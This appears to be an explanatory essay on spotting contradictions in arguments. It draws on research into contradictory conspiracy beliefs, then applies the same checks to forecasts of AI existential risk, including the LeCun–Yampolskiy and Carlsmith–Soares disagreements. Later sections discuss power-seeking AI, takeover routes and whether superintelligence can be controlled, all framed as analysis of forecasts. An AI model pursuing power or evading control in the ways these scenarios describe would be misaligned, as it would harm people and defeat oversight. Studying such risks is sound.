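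In a second study, 102 students read about the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, then rated the theory that he was already dead before the raid and the theory that he was still alive. Belief in the two theories had a correlation of 0.21, which disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far each student thought the American government was hiding something. Wood and colleagues concluded that people who distrust the authorities will give some support to almost any theory that contradicts the official story, even theories that contradict one another.

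Journalists and academics reported this as showing that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, objected that the correlations could have arisen even if nobody in either study believed any of the theories. The average rating for Diana's faked death was 1.52 out of 7, so a student who answered 2 was above average while still disagreeing almost completely. Hagen also noted that rogue agents and business enemies could have worked together, so the strongest correlation did not involve a contradiction.

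Hagen's other objection was that the researchers had confused credence with belief. In the bin Laden study, students rated how far they agreed with each theory and how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering they found it. Someone can reasonably find two rival theories equally plausible. Hagen borrows an example from the philosopher Lee Basham, in which someone who has lost their keys thinks they are quite likely in the front door and just as likely in the kitchen, without believing they are in both places.

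### How people who believe neither theory produce a correlation

To illustrate Hagen's point about the numbers, suppose 100 people rate the theories that Diana was murdered and that she faked her death.

| Number of people | Rating of "she was murdered" | Rating of "she faked her death" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |

Nobody believes both theories, and the 20 people who believe one reject the other, yet the two ratings are positively correlated. The average rating of each theory is 1.6. The correlation is the mean product of each person's distances from the two averages, divided by the variance (the mean squared distance from the average), which is the same for both theories here. The 80 sceptics are 0.6 below average on both theories, so the product for each is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The other 20 are each 4.4 above average on the theory they believe and 0.4 above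 on the one they reject, because they rate it 2, so the product for each is 1.76. The mean product is 0.64 and the variance is 2.24, so the correlation is 0.64 ÷ 2.24, or about +0.29, which is higher than in the bin Laden study. Among the 20 believers alone, the correlation is −1.

Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether something like this had happened in the real surveys. They ran four studies with a total of 7,641 participants and registered their predictions in advance. Participants rated 28 pairs of contradictory theories, some used in more than one study, on subjects such as Diana, bin Laden, Hitler's death, climate change and COVID-19, and said whether they believed the official story of each event. If conspiracy theorists really tend to believe contradictory theories, belief in one theory of a pair should correlate positively with belief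 in the other among people who reject the official story.

Among all participants, the correlation was positive for all 28 pairs of theories, as Wood and colleagues would have predicted. It was also positive for all 28 among people who believed the official story, most of whom rejected both theories. The results were very different among people who rejected the official story.

| Participants | Pairs of theories | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | No clear correlation |
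|---|---|---|---|---|
| 796 in the United Kingdom | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5,261 in the Netherlands | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 796 in the United States | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 788 in the United States | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

When van Prooijen and colleagues combined the four studies, the average correlation was 0.40 for everyone and 0.43 for believers in the official story, but −0.13 for people who rejected it. Among those who rejected it, the correlation was −0.25 for the most obvious contradictions, in which a person would have to be both dead and alive, and close to zero for the other pairs. The Dutch study fits this account least well, with a correlation of 0.33 between the theories that warming is natural and that there is no warming. It was also the only study in which people could say they were unsure about the official story. The unsure group had positive correlations on all four subjects, which van Prooijen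 and colleagues think may reflect similar uncertainty about each explanation.

In the third study, only 39 people rejected the official story of bin Laden's death, and only 29 rejected the official story of Elvis Presley's. The correlations within these groups are therefore imprecise, but the small numbers also mean that few people in the survey could have believed two conspiracy theories about the same death.

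A negative correlation doesn't prove that nobody believes both theories, though. Suppose that of 100 people who reject the official story, 45 rate the theories 6 and 2, 45 rate them 2 and 6, and ten rate both 6. The correlation is about −0.82, even though one person in ten accepts a contradiction. To find out how many people believe both theories, researchers have to count them. Van Prooijen and colleagues found some, though not many.

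### Counting the people who accept both

Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, asked 252 Serbian students whether they agreed or disagreed with theories familiar in Serbia, with no middle option. They found that 48.4 per cent agreed with both theories in at least one contradictory pair. Most of these students agreed with rival theories about where HIV was manufactured, as 42 per cent of the whole sample did. Only 2 per cent agreed both that the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević was murdered in prison and that he faked his death there. For the paramilitary leader known as Arkan, 9 per cent agreed both that the secret service killed him and that he faked his death.

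The researchers then interviewed 26 of the students who had agreed with contradictory theories, and asked how both could be true. Some of the students who had given several origins for HIV said they cared only that someone had made it deliberately. When the theories together implied that someone was both dead and alive, every student who gave a considered explanation treated the theories as possibilities. "Either he was killed, or he staged his own death," one said. As Lukić and colleagues put it, the students meant "either A or B" and the questionnaire had recorded "both A and B".

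That explanation doesn't cover everyone. Petrović and Žeželj studied contradictory theories about COVID-19 in *Both a bioweapon and a hoax* (2022), and Petrović's doctoral thesis, *Consistently Inconsistent* (2025), gives the figures. In a survey of 290 people, 40 per cent thought that both theories in at least one contradictory pair were more likely true than not. For example, 17 per cent accepted both that the virus was a bioweapon made to depopulate the planet and that it was no worse than a common cold. More than half of these people, 9 per cent of the sample, rated both theories "definitely true", which is hard to read as keeping an open mind. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for Serbians in general.

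The same participants also rated pairs of contradictory sayings, such as that some people are beyond repair and that everyone can grow and change. Ninety-nine per cent agreed with both sayings in at least one pair, and the average participant did so for five of the eleven pairs. Contradicting oneself about generalities seems normal, perhaps because people think of different cases each time. Petrović later interviewed 15 people about their contradictory beliefs and found that they knew about the contradictions and didn't mind them. Three experiments with 1,071 participants in total failed to make people less tolerant of contradictions.

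How we count such people depends on what they mean by "agree". Nera and Sutton (2025), in *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?*, tested Hagen's and Basham's suspicion that people who agree with a conspiracy theory often just find it plausible. Sutton also co-wrote the 2012 paper. In a survey of 582 Americans, participants completely agreed with a theory 1,120 times, and in 74 per cent of those cases they said the evidence definitely proved it. In another survey, ratings of agreement correlated more closely with ratings of truth (0.92) than with ratings of plausibility (0.82). So someone who completely agrees with a claim usually believes it, though in about a quarter of cases they may be less sure. Nera and Sutton did not analyse contradictory theories, and people might use the scale differently when two claims exclude each other.

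### What this means for judging a camp

Someone could easily repeat the 2012 mistake with forecasts about AI. Suppose 100 people rate two claims, that AI will stall before it becomes dangerous and that it will become immensely powerful but remain easy to control. If 80 of them are pessimists who reject both claims, and the 20 optimists each accept one and reject the other, the ratings could match those in the invented survey about Diana. A careless researcher could then report that people who believe one optimistic argument tend to believe another that contradicts it. If most of the people surveyed were optimists, pessimists would seem to contradict themselves in the same way about whether the first AI catastrophe will come from a system pursuing its own goals and whether it will come from terrorists using an obedient one.

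Counting how many of the writers examined assert both claims avoids this. A critic who finds four should also say whether they came from ten writers or a thousand. A long list of contradictory pairs may show only that the camp is large. The critic also needs to check whether each writer asserts both claims or is open to either. Lukić and colleagues checked by asking, and a reader can often ask a living author too, or look for words such as "might" and "if".

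The surveys also suggest that people are more likely to contradict themselves in general rules than in specific claims. Few people say that a man is both dead and alive, but almost everyone agrees with sayings that conflict. Few writers are likely to say in one essay that AI will both stall and take over the world, so a critic should look first at a writer's general rules, such as one about whether past technologies are a guide to AI.

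## Writing a case out so that it can be checked

To check a case for contradictions, a reader first has to work out what its author claimed. That is rarely easy with essays and interviews, because people spread one argument over several pages, skip steps that seem obvious to them, and state a conclusion more strongly in the title than in the text. The reader therefore begins by rewriting the case as a list of short claims.

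Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, wrote such a list by hand in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wanted to find weaknesses in the pessimists' most common argument for existential risk, or "x-risk", and started by stating it as three claims with reasons.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goals may come to pursue them more consistently over time.
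2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Safe goals that are also useful seem hard to find, harmful goals that are useful for a while seem easy to find, and nobody knows how to give a system any particular goal reliably.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. They would destroy humanity quickly, or gradually take control by gaining power and resources, or both.

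Numbering the claims let Grace say exactly where the argument might fail. For example, "goal-directed" may mean different things in claims 1 and 2. A company might want a system that reliably makes a shop profitable, but claim 2 is about systems that would seize any resource that helped them reach their goal. If the reasons for claim 1 support only the milder meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow. Grace thought the risk was a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

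### The conclusion, the speakers and the dates

Grace's argument concludes that the future will be bad, but gives no date or probability. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 version with Grace as its main author, separately states two assumptions, that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action to reduce the danger. Someone could accept the whole argument and still put the risk at 5 per cent, because they expect people to take such action. To check a forecast, a reader has to write down a conclusion such as "AI will cause human extinction before 2100, with a probability of at least 20 per cent", then ask which of the forecaster's arguments support it.

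The reader also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both sides of the debate switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk without saying whether these differ. A reader who treats them as one conclusion may list an argument about a deadly terrorist attack as an argument for extinction. Assigning the writer a more extreme conclusion than they hold is just as bad, because it makes their arguments look weaker than they are.

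Each argument needs a speaker and a date. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, suggesting that people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through people misusing it. Without the dates, he would seem to hold both views at once.

Swoboda and colleagues wrote out three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk, but deliberately attributed the premises to no one. That is a fair way to test an argument, but it can't show whether a particular person contradicts themselves. AI Impacts lists four people who "probably" endorse the pessimists' argument, with a dated quotation from each, and invites corrections. One of its authors, Nathan Young, was 80 per cent confident on average that the people quoted would endorse this use of their words. If each attribution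 independently had an 80 per cent chance of being right, all four would be right with a probability of about 41 per cent. Anyone accusing a particular person of a contradiction needs better evidence than these attributions, preferably both claims in the person's own words.

### Splitting and labelling the premises

The reader next splits each argument into premises that could be true or false separately. A sentence contains two premises if someone could accept one half and reject the other. Whole arguments can overlap. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives ten arguments but warns that they often describe the same route to catastrophe in different terms. A reader who counts them as ten independent reasons will overestimate the strength of the case.

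Labeling each premise shows what kind of evidence could settle it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses five labels. The table illustrates them with claims that the paper's method extracted from podcast interviews.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What is or was the case | Software verification never reaches complete certainty. |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually. |
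| Cause | What brings about or prevents something else | A personal AI assistant will block other systems' attempts to manipulate its owner. |
| Definition | What a term includes | Claims that nobody can test are speculation and not science. |
| Value | What is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable. |

Time will settle many forecasts, and research can test claims about causes, but people who disagree about values may have to negotiate. Claims are easy to mislabel, especially as facts. For example, the method labelled as a fact the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI systems designed to capture human intimacy function as weapons of mass destruction. That claim is closer to a judgement of how harmful the systems are, and no measurement would settle it.

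### Premises that the speaker left out

One earlier argument was that AI systems will improve next year because they have improved every year for a decade. People who make it may be assuming that whatever improves for ten years always improves for an eleventh, which is false, or that companies will keep paying for the research behind the improvements, which is plausible. If they leave the assumption unstated, a hostile reader will supply the false one, and a friendly reader may supply one they never had in mind. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) reports that the logicians Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis denied that any unstated assumption is logically necessary to an argument. It disputes this and proposes criteria for finding such assumptions.

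How generously to read an argument depends on the reader's purpose. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, the character Charmides defends adding whatever claims and evidence would make an argument stronger, a practice now known as steelmanning. Another character, Lysis, wants to judge what the person offered, given what they probably knew and believed. Charmides' approach suits someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, but Lysis's is better for checking a person's case for contradictions, because claims the reader adds may create contradictions that weren't in the original.

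Some added premises only repeat the argument. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, points out that a reader can make any incomplete argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", although Jacquette thinks it would be wrong to ban every such addition. Koçak and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. Their method listed ten premises, six of them unstated, and one of the six, that arguments for existential risk "are unfounded speculation", restated the conclusion.

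A worse mistake is to strengthen what someone said. The economist Paul Krugman, arguing that a universal basic income was not currently warranted, said he didn't see robots taking all our jobs. The method added the premise that the idea of robots taking all our jobs is false. It then compared this with the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that job losses would increase rapidly after about five years, and reported that Krugman "denies that robots will take all jobs in the future". This turned his remark about the present into a forecast, which he hadn't made in the words the method recorded.

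The reader marks every premise they supplied and looks for evidence that the speaker would accept it. Grace found a good way to notice a missing premise without inventing one, by rewriting the argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to end humanity. A defender can reply that corporations are made of people, or that they are not smart or consistent enough, but the argument then needs to state that difference as a premise.

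Finally, the reader notes how sure the speaker sounds. Grace's statement uses "may", "likely", "probably" and "very likely" for different claims, and a summary that turns them all into "will" could create contradictions. Copying the speaker's own word is safest, since a reader who converts "probably" into 70 per cent has invented a number. Koçak and colleagues' method gives each premise a confidence score that measures how clearly the speaker expressed the premise, so someone who says very clearly that AI might stall could get a high score for a claim they are unsure about.

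### Using language models to write out hundreds of cases

Writing out one case by hand can take hours. Koçak and colleagues automated it for interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many well-known optimists and pessimists, using nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised what a guest said about AI's risks and effects on people. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final one. DeepSeek and Claude then separately extracted each conclusion and its premises from the final summary, and GPT-4.1 chose between their versions or combined them.

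The models joined the premises with three symbols. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow means that one thing implies another, and a caret (^) attaches a value judgement to a claim. An invented example is "AI will replace many drivers" + "drivers struggle to find other work" ⇒ "many drivers will lose income" ^ "this would be bad". The researchers call a sequence like this a reasoning chain.

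Of 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 76.0 per cent had an argument with at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises, 39.7 per cent of their definitions and 32.3 per cent of their causal premises unstated, but only about 9 per cent of their facts and 5 per cent of their forecasts. Causal premises made up 28.4 per cent of all premises, so readers who write out a case by hand can expect to supply many claims about causes as well as values.

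Only 118 conclusions, or 6.1 per cent, rested on more than one chain, but many guests may still have piled up arguments like the kettle borrower. The models found more than five conclusions per guest per episode on average, so a guest who gave four reasons for thinking AI safe might be recorded as having four conclusions. A single chain can also contain several separate routes to its conclusion.

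To test the method, two doctoral students wrote out the arguments in 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In June 2026, after the researchers had improved the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same 30 summaries without reservation, and they found nothing invented. But they checked the chains against the summaries, not the interviews, so they could not have caught a hedge that a summary had dropped. Language models can also favour an analysis that fits what they already expect, as Yang's experiment with AI agents showed, so a reader who wants to criticise a guest should go back to the transcript.

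### Where optimists and pessimists part

The researchers then compared guests on existential risk, jobs, and people's relationships with one another. On existential risk, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, which gave 9,182 pairs from different people. They used the models to check whether one speaker could hold both conclusions in each pair, and the result was no for 7,526 pairs, or 82 per cent. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a root if it didn't depend on any other. If two people resolved a root clash, the clashes that depended on it would disappear.

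The table compares the roots with what the researchers would expect if clashes simply followed the mix of premises that people used.

| Label | Share of root clashes | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

About two thirds of the root clashes concerned causes or forecasts. Nearly one in five concerned facts, half as many as expected. The two camps may mostly agree about the facts, or they may cite different ones, which would also produce few clashes because two premises can only clash if they are about the same thing.

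Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they refined jet engines over decades. He thinks people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue, and says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough.

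Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can control superintelligence in the long run. He compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, and said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. He expects AI systems to modify themselves, which would undermine any guarantee about them. An existential catastrophe also leaves no second chance, unlike a failure in ordinary computer security.

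The models found seven clashes between them, three of them roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast);
- whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable (a cause);
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody can recover from (labelled a fact).

The other four, including the dispute over which analogy to use, depend on the forecast. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement is not about values.

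The third root is less clear than its label suggests. Countermeasures may have followed past breakthroughs even if extinction allows no second chance, so LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about what to infer from history rather than about what happened. Their conclusions also lack dates and probabilities. If the risk were 1 per cent, LeCun could say that people overstate it, Yampolskiy could say that nobody can guarantee safety, and both would be right.

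### Checking one person against themselves

Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any argument was sound, and they left out pairs in which the same person gave both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion. There were 72 such pairs, 40 on existential risk, 18 on jobs and 14 on relationships. Someone looking for contradictions could start with these and ask the same question, whether one speaker can hold both conclusions. If not, the episode dates would show whether the guest might have changed their mind.

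That would still miss a kettle defence, because its arguments all support the same side. To find one, a reader has to compare the premises within a single person's case. LeCun's case has 15 premises, which makes 105 pairs to compare. These four rows show the kind of record the reader needs. They include a column for how sure the speaker sounds, which the researchers' tables lack.

| LeCun's premise, as the models recorded it | Label | Stated or supplied | How sure it sounds |
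|---|---|---|---|
| People have no significant incentive to give AI a drive to dominate. | Fact | Stated | Sure |
| If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. | Cause | Stated | Sure, but only if some go rogue |
| Superintelligence will arrive gradually. | Forecast | Stated | Sure |
| Breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry. | Cause | Stated | Sure |

LeCun's expectation that no AI will go rogue doesn't contradict his plan for what to do if one does, because the "if" makes the plan a fallback. Gradual arrival and quick spreading are also compatible, because one is about how fast AI improves and the other is about how fast companies copy one another. Comparing pairs isn't enough, though, since three claims can be inconsistent together even when any two of them are compatible, like the majority's three answers in the climate panel example.

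The models supplied unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. That is a sensible way to interpret most people, but it can hide the contradictions a critic is looking for, because it favors additions that fit the rest. A careless addition can also create a contradiction, as it might have for Krugman. So the reader should compare the stated premises first, and treat any conflict that depends on a supplied premise as a question for the speaker. LeCun stated all 15 of his premises, but Andreessen stated only four of his ten, so checking Andreessen's case would mostly produce questions.

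## Telling a contradiction from a set of alternatives

Someone can honestly offer two arguments that cannot both be right. A doctor who doesn't yet know the cause of a rash may say it is either an infection or an allergy, and give reasons for each. The kettle borrower went wrong by asserting all his answers at once. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, because people often have to go to court before they know exactly what happened.

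### Pleading in the alternative

In law, "pleading in the alternative" means presenting several versions of a case that may exclude one another. Rule 8 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2022) allows this in American federal courts, where one side may put forward any number of claims or defences, even if they are inconsistent. A company sued over a heater that caught fire might plead that it didn't make the heater, and that if it did, the customer blocked the vent. The company may not know which is true until its engineers have seen the heater.

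Rule 11 still applies, according to a 2007 note in the same document, and it limits what a party can plead. Under the wording in Justia's *Rule 11*, a party making a factual claim must have evidence for it or say that it expects to find some after investigating. A denial needs evidence too, or a reasonable basis in belief or in lack of information. The kettle borrower would fail this test because he knows whether he took the kettle home, so he can't plead ignorance.

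An English judge set similar limits in a dispute over the painter Francis Bacon. In *Clarke v Marlborough Fine Art (London) Ltd & Anor* (Patten, 2001), Bacon's executor, Brian Clarke, brought claims against the gallery that had handled Bacon's work. Clarke originally claimed that the gallery was Bacon's agent under a contract, and that even if no contract existed, Bacon had trusted the gallery to act in his interests. He later asked to add a claim that Bacon had agreed to move to a New York gallery in 1978, and stayed only because one of the men running Marlborough threatened him with trouble over his Swiss bank accounts and exposure to the English tax authorities. This is hard to reconcile with Bacon having trusted the gallery completely.

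Clarke did not know firsthand which story was right, and the person who might have known best was dead. According to Mondaq, the judge held that people in this position may plead inconsistent facts in the alternative, as long as there is plausible evidence for each version.

Both conditions also make sense for forecasts. Nobody has personal knowledge of what AI will do in 2050, so a forecaster may keep several incompatible accounts of it open, but each account needs some evidence of its own. A forecaster has less excuse for offering incompatible accounts of what they saw, said or built. The comparison with a court is limited, because a court can hear the evidence and then choose one version, while a forecaster has to arrive at one probability with all the versions still open.

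### Combining premises that exclude each other

Probability theory has a formula for this. Call the conclusion C, and call the premises A₁, A₂ and so on, where no two of them can both be true. Then:

P(C) = sum of P(Aᵢ) × P(C given Aᵢ)

The forecaster multiplies their credence in each premise by the probability of the conclusion given that premise, then adds the results. The credences in the premises can total at most 1. If they total less, the remainder is the forecaster's credence that none of the premises is true, and that possibility needs its own term in the sum.

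Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 that takeoff will be fast, lasting only months, and 0.5 that it will be slow. The forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3 if takeoff is fast, 0.1 if it is slow, and 0 if there is no takeoff. A second speaker accepts these chances of catastrophe but argues as though fast and slow takeoff each had a probability of 0.7.

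| | Forecaster's credence | Chance of catastrophe if true | Forecaster's result | Second speaker's credence | Second speaker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| No takeoff | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.28 |

A forecaster can write one essay on the dangers of a fast takeoff and another on the dangers of a slow one without contradicting themselves. They do contradict themselves if they give each a probability of 0.7, because takeoff can't be both fast and slow, and the probabilities add up to 1.4. In one such case, the error raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from 17 to 28 per cent. A book can contain the same mistake without stating either probability, if one chapter leaves the reader 70 per cent convinced that takeoff will be fast and another leaves them 70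 per cent convinced that it will be slow.

A figure of 28 per cent doesn't look wrong by itself. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a fast takeoff and 0.1 in a slow one would also get 0.27 + 0.01, or 0.28, and their credences are coherent. A reader can tell the two cases apart only by checking the credences in the premises. If the second speaker scaled their credences down to 0.5 each, they would get 20 per cent.

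Optimists can also give incompatible scenarios probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose an optimist gives a credence of 0.7 to AI stalling, which would make catastrophe impossible, and 0.7 to AI becoming powerful but easy to control, which would leave a 95 per cent chance of safety. The total probability of safety is then 0.7 + (0.7 × 0.95) = 1.365, which is more than any probability can be. An optimist who never does this sum may just feel very sure of safety.

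Carefully written cases often mark their alternatives, as Grace does when she says that AI systems with bad goals would take over quickly, gradually, or both. Someone unsure which to expect could give the quick route a credence of 0.4 and the gradual route 0.3, for a total credence of 0.7 in a takeover if the two exclude each other.

A person can reasonably fear several incompatible futures and still have trouble deciding what to do about them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) makes this point about AI. Some dangers call for more control, such as letting only governments and trusted organisations use the most powerful models. Others, such as a few people gaining too much power, call for spreading AI widely. According to the paper, neither extreme is likely to work. A pessimist who cites the first kind of danger to demand restrictions and the second to demand openness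 still has to say which matters more, and by roughly how much.

### Routes that can happen together

The formula doesn't work when the premises can be true at the same time. Suppose someone thinks AI systems might cause a catastrophe by seizing weapons, designing a disease, or wrecking the systems that supply food and power, and gives each route a 10 per cent chance. If only one could happen, the chance of a catastrophe would be 30 per cent. But more than one could happen, so adding the three figures would count some futures more than once.

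If the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 27 per cent.

Routes to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, though. All three of these may need an AI system that can outwit the people trying to stop it. The table shows what happens if the three routes depend on one such condition and are otherwise independent, with each route still having a 10 per cent chance overall.

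| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 12% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the second and third routes add nothing, because all three happen whenever the condition holds. A pessimist who says that there are many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe may be right, but the number of ways is weak evidence of how large the risk is. A reader should ask what condition all the ways share, and how likely it is. The same goes for an optimist who lists three safeguards that sound independent, such as company testing, government inspection and public pressure, if all three depend on somebody noticing the danger in time.

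### Does a catastrophe need many things to go wrong?

Pessimists disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would require a long run of failures or could come about in many ways. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke one kind of catastrophe into six premises. The catastrophe involves AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true.

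Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, replied with his own off-the-cuff figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems, and afford to. | 65% | 85% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 100% |
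| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 95% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 95% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

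Carlsmith considered his estimate imprecise. He got answers from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high figures for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He also said that 5 per cent was a lower bound, since AI could take power even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He thought such cases would add only a percentage point or two.

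Soares objected to the method as well as the figures. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near a half. Whatever the subject, that pushes the answer towards 1 in 64 (about 1.6 per cent) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5 per cent) with three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between the two, and Soares worried that the format had produced most of it.

His best argument was that the method can produce the opposite answer just as easily, because it makes whichever outcome has the long list of requirements look unlikely. Someone could say that humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of giving AI safe goals is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Soares suggested 50, 75 and 60 per cent as figures that a cautious person might give, though they weren't his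 own. Multiplied together, they give humanity a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving.

Carlsmith had also written his argument in positive form, as six ways for things to go well, which gave a 95 per cent chance of safety. He did this because the wording of a question may change people's estimates. Soares pointed out that the rewording did not address the number of steps. Any one of the six ways is enough for safety, so the calculation is equivalent, and middling probabilities for each will make safety look nearly certain.

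Carlsmith's version with only three premises is better evidence for him. It also gave about 5 per cent, whereas the figure should have been higher if Soares's worry were right. But Carlsmith admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Soares's own estimate was 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six, which he took as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the problem himself.

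Carlsmith answered Soares in comments on the reply. He said some claims do need many things to happen together, such as a forecast that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought it would be silly to refuse to multiply the probabilities in such a case. He argued that an AI catastrophe requires at least that people build powerful AI, that making it safe is hard, and that they fail. He could think of routes that avoided one of his premises, but he didn't believe they made up close to half the risk.

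He also found that the weak point in the survival argument is the word "only". Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community if the technical problem were easy. If its chance of surviving with at least one of the three requirements missing were 30 per cent, the formula for exclusive premises would give 0.225 × 1 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 per cent, double the original figure.

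The two lists can be checked against each other. If surviving means avoiding Carlsmith's catastrophe, the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must total 100 per cent. But someone who accepts both lists as strictly necessary, along with the figures of 5 per cent for catastrophe and 22.5 per cent for survival, is left with a 72.5 per cent chance of neither. So at least one list contains something that isn't strictly necessary, or some of the figures are too low. Soares thought this was the real test for an estimate like Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith said he found the suggestion helpful.

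Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from the third and fifth premises, not from the method. Soares's figure for each is more than twice Carlsmith's, and together these differences multiply the answer by more than five. They reflect a disagreement about how people will respond to early accidents. Carlsmith expects such accidents to frighten companies and governments into acting, and points to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares points to COVID-19. He called it a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that the world would waste it.

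### Long chains of steps

Soares is describing what Eliezer Yudkowsky, another well-known pessimist, called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2016 after a famous forecasting failure. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74 per cent.

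Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes for estimates like this:

- People give each stage the probability it seems to have now, when they should imagine that every earlier stage has already happened and ask what they would have learned from it.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the end, so that some stages aren't needed.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who wants to reject a claim will be tempted to add more.

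An invented example shows how large an error the first mistake can cause. Suppose that a catastrophe needs six safeguards to fail, and that people are either generally good or generally bad at handling dangerous technology, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Each safeguard has a 20 per cent chance of failing if they are good at it and an 80 per cent chance if they are bad at it. The overall chance that any one safeguard fails is therefore 50 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent. But the formula for exclusive premises gives 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶, or 13 per cent. The product is too low because, after seeing five safeguards fail, we would be nearly certain that people were bad at this and would give the sixth about an 80 per cent chance of failing.

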